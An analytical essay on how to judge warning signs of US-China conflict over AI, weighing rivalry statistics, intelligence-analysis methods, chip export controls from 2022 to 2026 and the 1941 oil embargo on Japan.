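# Signposts of Great-Power Conflict over AI: How to Tell Managed US-China Rivalry from a Slide toward War

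## Two kinds of rivalry and how a signpost is judged

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. They compete over computer chips, researchers and military uses of the technology. They also trade heavily with each other, and both have nuclear weapons. Their competition may continue like this for decades, or it could end in war. *A strategy for staying out*, a paper from the Brookings think tank on American support for Taiwan, estimates that a war over the self-governing island, which China claims, would probably kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side. It also cites a risk of nuclear escalation and a global economic loss that could reach tens of trillions of dollars.

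Observers have proposed many early signs of whether the rivalry is staying managed or sliding toward war, including new export controls (legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or know-how abroad), the opening or breakdown of official talks, military activity around Taiwan, preparations for war, spy trials, and leaders' talk of national survival. Almost any of these can look ominous when it happens, but whether it should change anyone's estimate of the risk of war depends on how often it also happens in rivalries that stay peaceful.

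### Managed rivalry and the slide toward conflict

In *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, Mazarr, Charap and colleagues (2021) tried to define a stable rivalry. They found little earlier work to draw on, as dozens of articles with "stability" in their titles never defined the word. Their own definition has two features.

One mark is that both sides accept a shared status quo. They need not like it, but they have to accept enough of it (each other's borders, some limits on the most destabilising weapons, the standing of each other's diplomats) that each can protect its vital interests without overturning the rest. The other mark is what Mazarr and colleagues call a resilient equilibrium, meaning that the relationship can take a shock and return to where it was, whereas in an unstable rivalry small actions set off large reactions. In a resilient relationship,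 governments respond to provocations proportionately and leaders can step back. Neither government reads too much into a minor move or mistakes an ally's recklessness for the rival's own plan.

A managed rivalry is intense competition in which both sides accept a shared status quo and the relationship recovers from shocks. A slide toward conflict is a run of changes that makes armed conflict between the rivals steadily more likely. Some rivalries fit neither definition, because the first describes a condition and the second a direction of change. For example, two governments can distrust each other and lack agreed rules for twenty years without getting closer to war.

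Crises occur in both kinds of rivalry. Mazarr, in *U.S.–China Relations in the Tank*, treats episodic crises as an inevitable part of great-power rivalry, so a crisis alone is weak evidence of which kind it belongs to. What happens in the months afterwards is better evidence. This makes the second mark, resilience, hard to use, since nobody can observe it in a quiet year. The first mark describes a managed rivalry well but is a poor way to forecast one, because it is partly a matter of definition. Mazarr and colleagues found it in every stable rivalry they examined, but they also write that stability is ruled out "by definition" where one side rejects the existing situation.

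Behind the two marks they place 21 factors in three groups. Eight are policies that governments choose:

- building forces strong enough to make the country feel safe;
- restraint in where those forces go and what they do;
- accepting the other government's legitimacy;
- competing over peripheral issues and leaving vital ones alone;
- keeping channels of communication open;
- personal relationships between leaders and officials;
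- keeping allies and proxies under control;
- making common rules and obeying them.

Eight more belong to the context, which neither government chooses. They are whether current weapons favour attack or defence, the actual losses an aggressor would face, the influence of domestic interest groups, how much each country values status and honour, disputes over resources, whether the two countries have a common enemy, economic interdependence, and whether each side can respond proportionately to a provocation.

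The last five are perceptions: whether one side thinks the other means to overthrow its political system or the international order, whether it believes it could defend itself, whether it feels respected, whether it expects extreme measures to do it more harm than good, and whether the two sides understand each other well enough to avoid a disastrous mistake. In this framework, policies and context affect the rivalry only through what each side believes about them. For example, Canada and Cuba are both weak neighbours of the United States, but they see American military power differently.

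AI is not on the list, so it would have to work through the factors that are, for example by shifting the balance toward attack or by convincing one government that the other will soon be able to disarm it. The second route seems more worrying, because Mazarr and colleagues conclude from the case histories that the most destabilising perception is that a rival threatens one's existence. Relations between Britain and Germany deteriorated sharply once British officials decided, around 1901 and 1902, that the new German fleet was meant for use against the British Isles.

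They also applied the framework to the United States and China as of 2019. Nuclear deterrents, the harm a major war would do and mutual trade all still favoured stability. But most of the eight policies pointed toward instability or were mixed, and the two governments' ideas of an acceptable status quo were diverging. They concluded that the rivalry "could be trending toward instability", and that it was too early to say whether the rivalry could absorb shocks.

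### Thirty-nine rivalries since 1816

A framework with 21 factors can fit almost any history, so the statistical part of the study matters more for prediction. Mazarr and colleagues started from political scientist William Thompson's list of pairs of states that saw each other as competitors, threats and enemies. They kept the pairs that included at least one great power and in which neither state was more than twice as strong as the other at the outset, which left 39 rivalries between 1816 and 2010.

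Twenty-eight of them, or 72%, led to war at some point. Six of those wars came within five years of the start of the rivalry, three more within ten and another three within twenty. Eleven came after 21 to 50 years and five later still. More than half of the rivalries that ended in fighting had therefore gone two decades without it, and a long peace is weaker reassurance than it feels. (The present US-China rivalry, which the list dates from 1996, has entered the 21-to-50-year band. That band is also thirty years wide, so it would collect many wars even if the risk never changed.)

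Mazarr and colleagues report that nuclear weapons made rivalries less likely to escalate to war. Of the 32 rivalries that began before 1946, 25 escalated to war, compared with one of the six that began later. The later figure doesn't match their totals of 39 rivalries and 28 wars. Subtracting the earlier cases leaves three wars in seven rivalries, or 43% rather than 17%. The one later war they count is presumably Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought from 1950 to 1953. If so, they left out the 1962 border war between China and India. The rate of escalation has still probably fallen since 1945, given how destructive nuclear war would be, but seven cases are too few to measure the drop.

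The researchers then looked at features that scholars often connect with war. For the 34 rivalries that had ended by 2010, the counts for power and territory come out like this:

| Feature of the rivalry | Rivalries | Led to war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Some imbalance | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Decisive imbalance | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| No territorial claims | 6 | 5 | 83% |
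| Claims in up to 20% of years | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Claims in 21–90% of years | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Claims in over 90% of years | 6 | 3 | 50% |

Territorial disputes are, if anything, associated with less war among these rivalries, contrary to theories that make territory the root of interstate rivalry. Unequal power looks more dangerous than equal power, but the bottom of that scale has only five cases. Five of the six finished rivalries with substantial trade led to war. That result deserves little weight, because trade figures are missing for about a third of the pairs and the wars in that part of the study add up to 31, while the whole list contains only 28. The one clear pattern is that no pair fought while both were democracies, which does not apply to the United States and China.

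Mazarr and colleagues did not find "any promising signposts or predictors" of which rivalries end in war, but they tested averages over whole rivalries. A country's mean share of trade across sixty years cannot show a change in the month before an invasion. Their result means that we cannot judge the danger from a rivalry's permanent features, but it leaves open whether particular events give warning. According to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, the "most reliable indicator" of when a war will erupt is that one side comes to see a shift in power as irreversible and intolerable. This is the idea behind theories of preventive war. It concerns a belief at a particular moment, whereas the RAND count used the average balance of power, so both findings can be right.

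Military incidents are very common in rivalries. In 22 of the 39 pairs, the two states had a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force, in more than a fifth of all years. Most years with a dispute ended without a war.

The 72% can also mislead because rivalries last so long. The periods on the list add up to roughly 2,100 years, and 28 first wars in that time is about 1.3% a year, or somewhat more if one counts repeat wars between the same pair. Even a rivalry with a yearly risk of only 2% would have a 64% chance of at least one war over fifty years. An observer who asks about the next twelve months therefore has to start from the yearly rate.

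### What makes an observation a signpost

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that should be more common in one state of the world than in another. It has to be chosen in advance because, after a war breaks out, people can read any earlier event as a warning. Intelligence analysts use a technique called *Indicators or Signposts of Change*. They write down competing hypotheses, list the events they would expect to see if each were true, and review the lists regularly. Analysts who disagree about which hypothesis is true can still agree beforehand on what would count as evidence.

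"More common in one state than in another" is the stricter requirement. Heuer (1999) calls this diagnosticity in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he first wrote for analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In his chapter on the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst draws a grid with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then strikes out any evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart. This step would remove plenty of alarming evidence about the United States and China. For example, both countries would raise military spending in a managed rivalry as well as in a slide toward conflict.

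Even a good signpost is not a prediction. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz points out that warning indicators traditionally showed a change in an opponent's military posture that made aggression more likely, but politicians and the public now expect a forecast of who will do what, where and when.

How much more likely is a matter of arithmetic, and other fields worked it out long ago. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, urged American intelligence agencies to keep score as radar operators and radiologists do. The necessary terms are few:

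- The **base rate** is how often the outcome occurs before any particular sign is taken into account.
- The **hit rate** is the share of cases leading to conflict in which the sign appeared beforehand.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of cases not leading to conflict in which the sign appeared anyway.
- The **likelihood ratio** is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It gives the distance that the sign should move an estimate. At a ratio of 1 the sign is worthless.

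Suppose, with invented numbers, that war follows 2% of the years in a rivalry. A thousand years of rivalry then contain 20 pre-war years and 980 others. A common sign, such as angry speeches, appears in 80% of the pre-war years and 20% of the others. A rare sign, such as the mass movement of blood supplies to the coast, appears in 60% of the pre-war years and 1% of the others.

| In 1,000 invented years | Common sign | Rare sign |
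|---|---|---|
| Appears in the 20 pre-war years | 16 | 12 |
| Appears in the 980 other years | 196 | about 10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 60 |
| Chance of war when the sign appears | about 7.5% | about 55% |
| Chance of war when it does not | about 0.5% | about 0.8% |

The odds of war after a sign appears are the earlier odds multiplied by the sign's likelihood ratio. Angry speeches, the common sign, raise the odds from 2 to 98 to 8 to 98, a probability of about 7.5%. Blood supplies on the move, the rare sign, raise them to 120 to 98, or about 55%. The rare sign is the better alarm even though it misses four wars in ten, because it rarely appears when no war is coming. But a year without angry speeches is slightly more reassuring than a year without blood supplies on the move.

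The 55% estimate is sensitive to the rare sign's false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 3% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall to about 29%. Telling those two rates apart takes records from hundreds of peaceful years, which nobody has for real signs of great-power war. Likelihood ratios in this field can therefore usually be given only as rough sizes, such as "around 2" or "well over 10".

McClelland's own example shows how hard it is to overcome a low base rate. A company believes that 2% of its staff use drugs, and it tests them with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is much better than physicians do when diagnosing appendicitis. Of every 1,000 employees, 68 test positive, but only 19 of those (28%) are users. He also warns against scoring forecasters by the percentage they get right. In the invented world above, someone who predicts peace every year is right 98%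 of the time but never warns of a war.

Most real signs are also matters of degree, so somebody has to decide how many ships or how strict an embargo should count. With a lower threshold, analysts catch more wars but raise more false alarms. McClelland notes that people move the threshold after a notorious mistake. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf but did not treat it as hostile, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down with 290 people on board. McClelland thinks the earlier miss probably made commanders in the Gulf more ready to fire. One pair of incidents cannot prove that, but people in laboratory experiments do shift their thresholds when the consequences of a miss or a false alarm change. The same Chinese exercise or American embargo may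 therefore alarm analysts more if they have recently missed a real threat.

A sign's lead time, the interval between the sign and the event it warns of, is separate from its accuracy. Missiles in the air are an almost perfect sign of war, but they leave diplomats no time to prevent it. Earlier signs tend to be vaguer because more can still change. Other signs also come late, though less obviously. NDU Press describes hostile ideology and abuse of the rival's people as strong but lagging indicators of a violent clash.

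Governments, like pilots trying to avoid radar, have an interest in deceiving observers. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of analytic methods, lists concealed intentions and capabilities among the standing difficulties of intelligence analysis. A rival that knows which signs the other side is watching can cause false alarms by bluffing and reduce hits by keeping its actions secret. Analysts therefore have reason to prefer a costly sign, an action too expensive to take as a bluff or as routine. Several signs together may be harder to fake than one, but they add little if they all have the same cause.

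### A war over AI and a war over Taiwan

All these rates depend on which event the sign is supposed to precede. "War between the United States and China" and "war over AI" are different events, but people discussing the AI race often conflate them.

In a war over AI, one side would attack because of what the other was building. The clearest published scenario is "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, explain it as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence in which rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Sabotage of a data centre could stop well short of war, but if the victim struck back and the exchange grew, the two would be fighting over AI.

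A war over Taiwan could start with a blockade, a declaration of independence or a collision at sea, even if nobody involved was thinking about AI. AI would still raise the stakes, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Brookings' *Cross-Strait Crossroads* (2026) examines whether the island's autonomy is a vital American interest or merely an important one, and lists technology competition among the factors that could change the answer.

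Higher stakes could make war more or less likely. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* discusses the semiconductor agreement of January 2026, which tied Taiwan's chip industry more closely to American industrial policy. The agreement may strengthen deterrence by giving Washington more to lose, but it may weaken deterrence if Beijing concludes that a little coercion would lead Washington to press Taipei for concessions to calm the markets.

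RAND's historical list also separates these matters. It records no territorial claim between the United States and China in their present rivalry, and it treats China and Taiwan as a separate pair with claims in more than 90% of years. RAND's 2025 follow-up, *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, treated Taiwan, the South China Sea and competition in science and technology as three distinct issues, though RAND has since withdrawn it for further review.

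The distinction changes how much weight a sign deserves. Landing craft gathering opposite Taiwan would greatly change the estimated chance of a US-China war, but would be almost no evidence about whether AI was the cause. A chip embargo is evidence of competition over AI, but it affects the chance of war only through what it leads Beijing to believe or do. An attack on a data centre would be evidence of both competition over AI and a higher risk of war. Since a war over AI is one kind of US-China war, its base rate cannot be higher than the rate for all US-China wars, and there is no past war over AI from which to estimate it.

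The same four questions apply to every proposed sign, from export controls to spy trials:

1. How often has it appeared before a war?
2. How often has it appeared when no war followed?
3. How much warning did it give?
4. How easily could a government fake or hide it, or an outsider misread it?

A single case cannot give a percentage for the first two, but it can show that a sign once appeared and no war followed, or that a war began without the sign. Even that much checking is rare for several of the signs people cite.

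## Export controls: escalation and truce, 2022 to 2026

Export controls leave a fuller public record than many other signs of rivalry, because a government usually has to publish a control before companies can obey it. People also compare the American restrictions on AI chips to the United States' decision to stop selling oil to Japan a few months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. "Chips is like oil back then," the investor Ray Dalio told an interviewer (Fortune, 2023).

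### From the chip rules of 2022 to the truce of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, issued the first broad package in October 2022. It restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. It also covered many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the policy, argues that this dragged in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the approach a "high fence around a small yard", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War controls. He meant strict limits on a few militarily useful technologies and open trade in the rest.

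BIS then expanded the controls, mainly in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's policy brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. In 2023 it changed the performance thresholds because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. In 2024 it added about 140 companies to its Entity List, which names firms that Americans may not supply without a licence. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

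The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In April it had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to stay within the earlier limits, and in July it allowed them again. Chinese officials then discouraged their companies from buying the chip.

The sharpest exchange came that autumn, and went from a new American rule to a truce in 31 days. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China widened its controls on rare earths. Chinese companies dominate the processing of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons. Beijing planned to require licences even for some foreign-made products containing traces of Chinese material. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day. On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping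 in South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend the ownership rule and the new rare-earth controls for a year.

### The moves of 2026

In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, which the United States had banned from sale to China that April. A year later, Washington was still allowing H200 sales to China case by case and refusing sales of Blackwell, the next generation.

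On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list of new technology controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 40 additions, of which 14 are bans and 26 are restrictions. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft would bar companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve national defence and core government work. It covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reported that a separate rule requiring exporters to register in advance took effect the same day.

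The United States next restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent time on advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this route, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS defines this as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of chips' computing capacity. Roughly 760 H200s, a small part of a large AI data centre, reach this threshold. Operators already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned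 buyers.

Congress wanted to go further. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that legislators were adding three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the sponsors got consent on 3 December from the last committee chairman whose approval they needed. The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

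| Date | Move | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts AI chips and chipmaking tools | Kept and widened |
| October 2023 | US changes the chip thresholds | Kept and widened |
| December 2024 | US lists about 140 more companies | Kept |
| January 2025 | US issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Not enforced from May 2025 |
| April 2025 | US stops H20 sales | Reversed in July 2025 |
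| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths | Left in place by the truce |
| September 2025 | US extends its list to subsidiaries | Suspended in November 2025 |
| October 2025 | China widens rare-earth controls | Suspended in November 2025 |
| December 2025 | US announces H200 sales | Still case by case in December 2026 |
| October 2026 | China drafts controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft |
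| November 2026 | US restricts remote use of chips | In force |
| December 2026 | Congress prepares a Blackwell ban | Not yet law |

### Five ways to count the pace

People who watch this record often say that the pace of controls is rising. Whether it is depends on what they count.

The simplest way to measure escalation is to count rules. The United States issued six main packages of tighter rules between October 2022 and November 2026, about one every ten months, with no clear acceleration. Four remain if we exclude the Diffusion Rule, which never took full effect, and the ownership rule, which lasted six weeks. The gaps between those four are 12, 14 and 23 months, so the pace appears to be slowing. A narrower January 2025 rule on how chip factories check their customers did survive, and counting it would change the result again. These counts omit the H20 ban because the government imposed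 it by letter to the company.

The November 2026 rule tightens controls on remote access, adds five countries and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, so an analyst could count it as one escalation, as several, or as several escalations and a retreat. Morrison Foerster's description of the whole period as expansion "in fits and starts" is fair.

The number of firms on the Entity List can understate the reach of export controls. The list grew by about 140 names in December 2024, but the ownership rule of September 2025 extended the controls to thousands of subsidiaries without adding a name.

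The rivalry looks much calmer when measured by the share of trade that export controls cover. Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion in the financial year ending January 2025, or about 3% of the nearly $600 billion in goods that the two countries traded in 2024. Even a total ban on such chips would leave most trade unaffected. But this measure would not capture the November 2026 rule, which concerns data centres in third countries, and it does not show how much a government values the 3%.

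The time China takes to retaliate has shortened since 2022. Its first major export control in the chip dispute, on the metals gallium and germanium, came nine months after the October 2022 package. It restricted graphite three days after the October 2023 package and banned sales of several metals to the United States one day after the December 2024 package. In 2025 the interval was ten days. A fast response may reflect anger, or officials may have had the list ready. The intervals also depend on which measures we count as retaliation. *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported that Beijing presented the draft controls of October 2026 as routine management not aimed at any country. AsiaOne linked them to competition with Washington. Nearly half of the additions concern solar power and biomedicine, which suggests that the routine explanation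 is at least partly true.

People use the number of suspended measures less than other counts, but it changes the assessment most. Governments dropped or suspended four of the five 2025 restrictions in the table within about four months. An index built only from announcements would show 2025 as the most dangerous year of the period, while an index of restrictions still in force at the end of the year would show little net change.

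### Whether a reversal tells more than an escalation

A managed rivalry, as defined earlier, recovers from shocks. New export controls are common whether or not a rivalry is heading for war, so another one is weak evidence either way. Recovery should be rarer in a slide toward conflict, so the apparent recovery in autumn 2025 is some evidence that the rivalry is managed.

Domestic politics also makes a reversal harder to dismiss as routine. Politicians in both American parties compete to look strict on chips. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, champions the AI Overwatch Act, while Senate Democrats pressed Trump about his dealings with Xi during the leaders' September 2026 meeting (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). A president who loosens a control faces political backlash at home, which gives the reversal some weight as a sign of restraint. But a legislator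 may propose a new control without thinking about war at all.

In 2025 each government found that it controlled something the other could not easily do without, and both stepped back. This is some evidence of restraint, but not that either accepts the status quo. They may be using the truce to find other suppliers so that they can withstand a harder fight later. Spending on new mines, refineries and chip factories would be some evidence of this, although a prudent government would want them anyway.

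Growing trade can also give false reassurance. Germany and the Soviet Union signed an enlarged trade agreement in January 1941, after Hitler had ordered planning for an attack. Soviet grain and oil were still crossing the border when Germany invaded that June. I would not want an index based on trade measures alone, because it would have shown the risk of war falling that January.

### The oil embargo of 1941

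*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes the two years of tightening trade restrictions that led to the American embargo on Japan. Washington was responding to Japan's war in China and, from September 1940, to its alliance with Germany and Italy. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, and the treaty lapsed in January 1940. In July 1940 Roosevelt banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some steel and scrap iron. He added all scrap iron in September, iron ore and steel in December, and copper, brass, zinc, nickel and potash in January 1941. After that, the list of banned goods grew almost every week.

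Ordinary oil stayed off the list. Japan imported 90% of its oil, 75–80% of it from the United States, and Roosevelt thought a complete cut-off would drive Japan to seize the wells of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. When Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, he froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japanese buyers needed official permission for each purchase. He meant to tighten and loosen this "noose" as he saw fit, but officials under Dean Acheson at the State Department, with allies at the Treasury, refused every application. When Roosevelt discovered in August that no oil was moving, he let the stoppage stand. Britain and the Netherlands had also acted against Japanese assets, and together the measures destroyed 50–75% of Japan's foreign trade.

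The embargo affected Japan's decision mainly by setting a deadline. Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought. On 6 September the director of the National Planning Board told a conference before the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Waiting therefore weakened the navy each month, and the oilfields to the south were lightly defended. Japan's leaders expected that taking them would mean war with the United States, and decided to strike first.

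Japan kept negotiating with the United States while under sanctions in 1941. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) is an exchange between the political scientist Dale Copeland and reviewers of his book *Economic Interdependence and War*. Copeland counts three rounds of Japanese diplomacy that year to get the sanctions relaxed, and he thinks Japan moved definitively toward war only in late November. The main obstacle to a deal was Washington's demand that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from both Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that Washington would ask for Manchuria and Korea next. The carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor sailed on 26 November, while Japanese diplomats were still negotiating in Washington.

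Historians disagree about how deliberate the embargo was. In Record's account, subordinates went further than Roosevelt intended. Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from the years after the First World War. Copeland argues that Roosevelt knowingly kept the sanctions in place because Japan would have attacked the Soviet Union if its oil supplies had been restored, and he needed the Soviets in the war against Hitler. The disagreement matters less for reading warning signs than for assigning blame, since Japan faced the same loss of oil in all three accounts.

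An observer who counted new restrictions would have been alarmed from July 1940, 17 months before the war. One who tracked the share of trade affected would have seen a sudden break in the summer of 1941, about four months before the war. The share of trade is the better measure in this case, and by that measure the chip controls are far from 1941. But the embargo was a response to Japanese troops moving into Indochina, which the observer would also have noticed, so it added less new information than it seems to in hindsight.

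### How chips differ from oil

If every sale of AI chips to China stopped tomorrow, Chinese companies could keep using the chips they own for years. The embargo would slow growth and leave China further behind, but unlike an oil embargo, it would not set a date by which China's navy ran out of fuel. Rented chips are a partial exception. Nobody can stockpile remote computing time, so a company that depends on it can lose it at once. In this respect, the rule of November 2026 resembles an oil embargo more than the earlier chip rules did.

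China can also make its own chips, although its best are weaker than the American ones, and it can still buy some H200s, whereas Japan produced hardly any oil. Japan also had few ways to retaliate against the United States, while China can withhold rare earths. This may be the most important difference, since mutual harm gave both governments a reason to stop escalating in 2025.

Conquest would not easily solve the problem either. War on the Rocks contrasts chips with older resources such as oil and farmland, which an invader gets by taking the territory, as Japan did in Indonesia. Taiwan's chip factories need foreign machines, materials, software and engineers, so they might not run for long after an invader captured them.

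This argument assumes that China would want to use the factories. An essay in the Cairo Review suggests that if Beijing believed American companies, using chips from Taiwan, were close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. Its aim could then be to stop production, which is much easier than taking it over. The essay offers no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, and argues that they have probably not worked through what a decisive AI lead would imply. Still, this possible route from chips to war has no close equivalent in 1941.

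### Expected trade and current trade

Copeland's broader theory explains why a control that affects 3% of trade could still matter. He argues that leaders care less about how much they trade today than about whether they expect to keep trading. A country that expects good access to markets and materials has a reason to stay at peace, but one that expects to lose that access may fight while it is still strong.

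He illustrates dependence with two countries that each start with an economy of 100 units. Trade raises one economy to 110. If the partner later cuts off trade, that economy falls to 85, below where it started, because its industries have come to rely on imports. The country's dependence is therefore 25 units, the 10 it gained plus a further 15 it would lose. The partner's economy rises only to 107 and would fall to 95, so its dependence is 12. The more dependent country has more to fear from a cut-off, and its expectations largely determine the danger.

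One of the reviewers, Patrick Shea, objected that a country can recover from a cut-off by rebuilding the industries it had given up. Copeland answered that recovery may come too late. A country that returns to its original level of 100 in five years has still fallen behind if its neighbours have meanwhile grown to 115, 120 and 130. This reasoning applies with some force to AI, where both governments worry about relative position. It also suggests that Chinese investment in domestic chips is a bad sign on this theory, because it shows that Beijing expects worse access in future, but that over time the investment reduces the harm a cut-off would do.

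On this theory, a truce with an expiry date may do less for peace than the shipments suggest. A one-year suspension restores trade for now but leaves next year's in doubt, and case-by-case approval of H200s supplies chips without any assurance of future supply. A ban in statute would be harder for a president to trade away than a BIS rule.

This is difficult to test. Copeland studied 40 periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and reports that 86.7% of them support his theory. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the reviewers, points out that every case is a crisis or war or leads up to one. The sample leaves out rivals who quarrelled over trade but stayed at peace, so it provides some evidence of how often the theory fits when conflict occurs, but almost none of how often it would wrongly predict conflict. Fordham also finds some of the case summaries too brief to support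 the codes in the table.

Expectations are also hard to observe. Copeland accepts that nobody has surveys of leaders' beliefs and relies on archives, which open decades too late for a warning. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, criticize this kind of work for not tracing expectations to objective features of the international system. To track expectations as they change, analysts would need to choose substitute measures in advance, such as stockpiles, the length of supply contracts and the price at which companies will switch to domestic chips.

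### Sanctions and militarised disputes

Statistical research covers many more cases, though most concern weaker states. *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (Lektzian and Sprecher 2007) examines whether sanctions replace military force or tend to come before it. In its theory, a government that accepts losses to punish another signals that it is serious, and the target may give in. But governments prefer sanctions that cost their own voters little, and the target may conclude that the sender isn't serious, leaving the sender to back down or use force. Democracies face this problem most, according to the theory, because their leaders make public commitments that are embarrassing to abandon while interest groups at home push for sanctions that cost them little.

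Their tests found a significantly higher probability of military force after sanctions. Democracies were highly likely to enter a militarised dispute, which need not involve fighting, after using sanctions. A statistically significant increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the use of force can still be unlikely. In an invented example, if sanctions doubled the yearly chance of a dispute from 3% to 6%, 94 of every 100 sanctioned pairs would still avoid one that year.

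Other findings are mixed. Peterson and Drury (*Sanctioning violence*, 2011) studied pairs of states from 1914 to 2000 and found that countries under sanctions were also more likely to face military action from states that had not imposed them. Sanctions may make the target look isolated and weak. But Petrescu (*Rethinking Economic Sanction Success*, 2007) found that sanctions against countries already in a dispute deterred later disputes.

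Severity may explain part of the difference. McCormack and Pascoe argued in 2017, according to the seminar notes *Sanctions, Aid, and Conflict*, that moderate sanctions can prevent war by slowing a dangerous shift in power, while very harsh ones can cause it. If the sender gains a great deal from the target's weakness, it cannot credibly promise to lift the sanctions, so the target has less reason to wait. Japan in 1941 fits this account of harsh sanctions well. As an example of moderate sanctions, they cite those imposed on Russia in 2014, which they credit with preventing the seizure of Kyiv. Russia tried to seize the city eight years later, so at best the sanctions delayed the attempt.

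It is uncertain how far research on sanctions applies to the chip controls. Researchers usually define a sanction as a measure meant to change the target's behaviour, whereas the chip controls are mainly meant to deny China a capability. BIS has not named a concession that would end them, and BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. Lektzian and Sprecher's concern that sanctions send a weak signal when they cost the sender little hardly applies, because the controls cost American firms a lot of money. McCormack and Pascoe's problem of credible promises is still relevant, because the United States benefits from slower Chinese progress whatever Beijing concedes.

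The most serious objection to this literature is that tense relations cause both sanctions and disputes. Two governments close to fighting will restrict trade and move troops, even if neither action leads to the other. Disputes can also cause sanctions. Statistical work on 1945 to 2001 that allowed for causation in both directions found that each raised the chance of the other.

This objection is close to decisive for someone deciding whether to impose a control, because it means that the raw correlation overstates the danger of doing so. It matters less to someone who only wants a warning, since an indicator can be useful without causing what it predicts. But a useful warning has to add information, and a new chip rule mostly confirms what anyone following the United States and China already knows, that relations are tense.

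### Export controls and the four questions

Trade restrictions have preceded some great-power wars but not others. The United States restricted trade with Japan well before Pearl Harbor. But Britain and Germany traded heavily until the week they went to war in 1914, and Germany and the Soviet Union were still trading when Germany invaded in June 1941. The United States imposed its full embargo on China in December 1950, after American and Chinese troops had begun fighting in Korea.

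Restrictions without war are far more common. The United States kept that embargo on China until 1971. It and its allies also limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years through a committee called CoCom, and no US-Soviet war followed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats CoCom as the closest precedent for the present controls. Political scientists have catalogued 1,412 sanctions that governments threatened or imposed between 1945 and 2005, when there were only a few dozen wars between states.

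A likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 seems about right for another typical chip rule. The yearly risk in RAND's list of rivalries is about 1.3%, and a ratio of 2 would raise it to about 2.6%. A sudden cut-off of most trade, or of something the target cannot replace, warrants a higher ratio. Even a ratio of 10 would raise the estimate only to about 12%, and the argument for a ratio that high depends heavily on the example of Japan.

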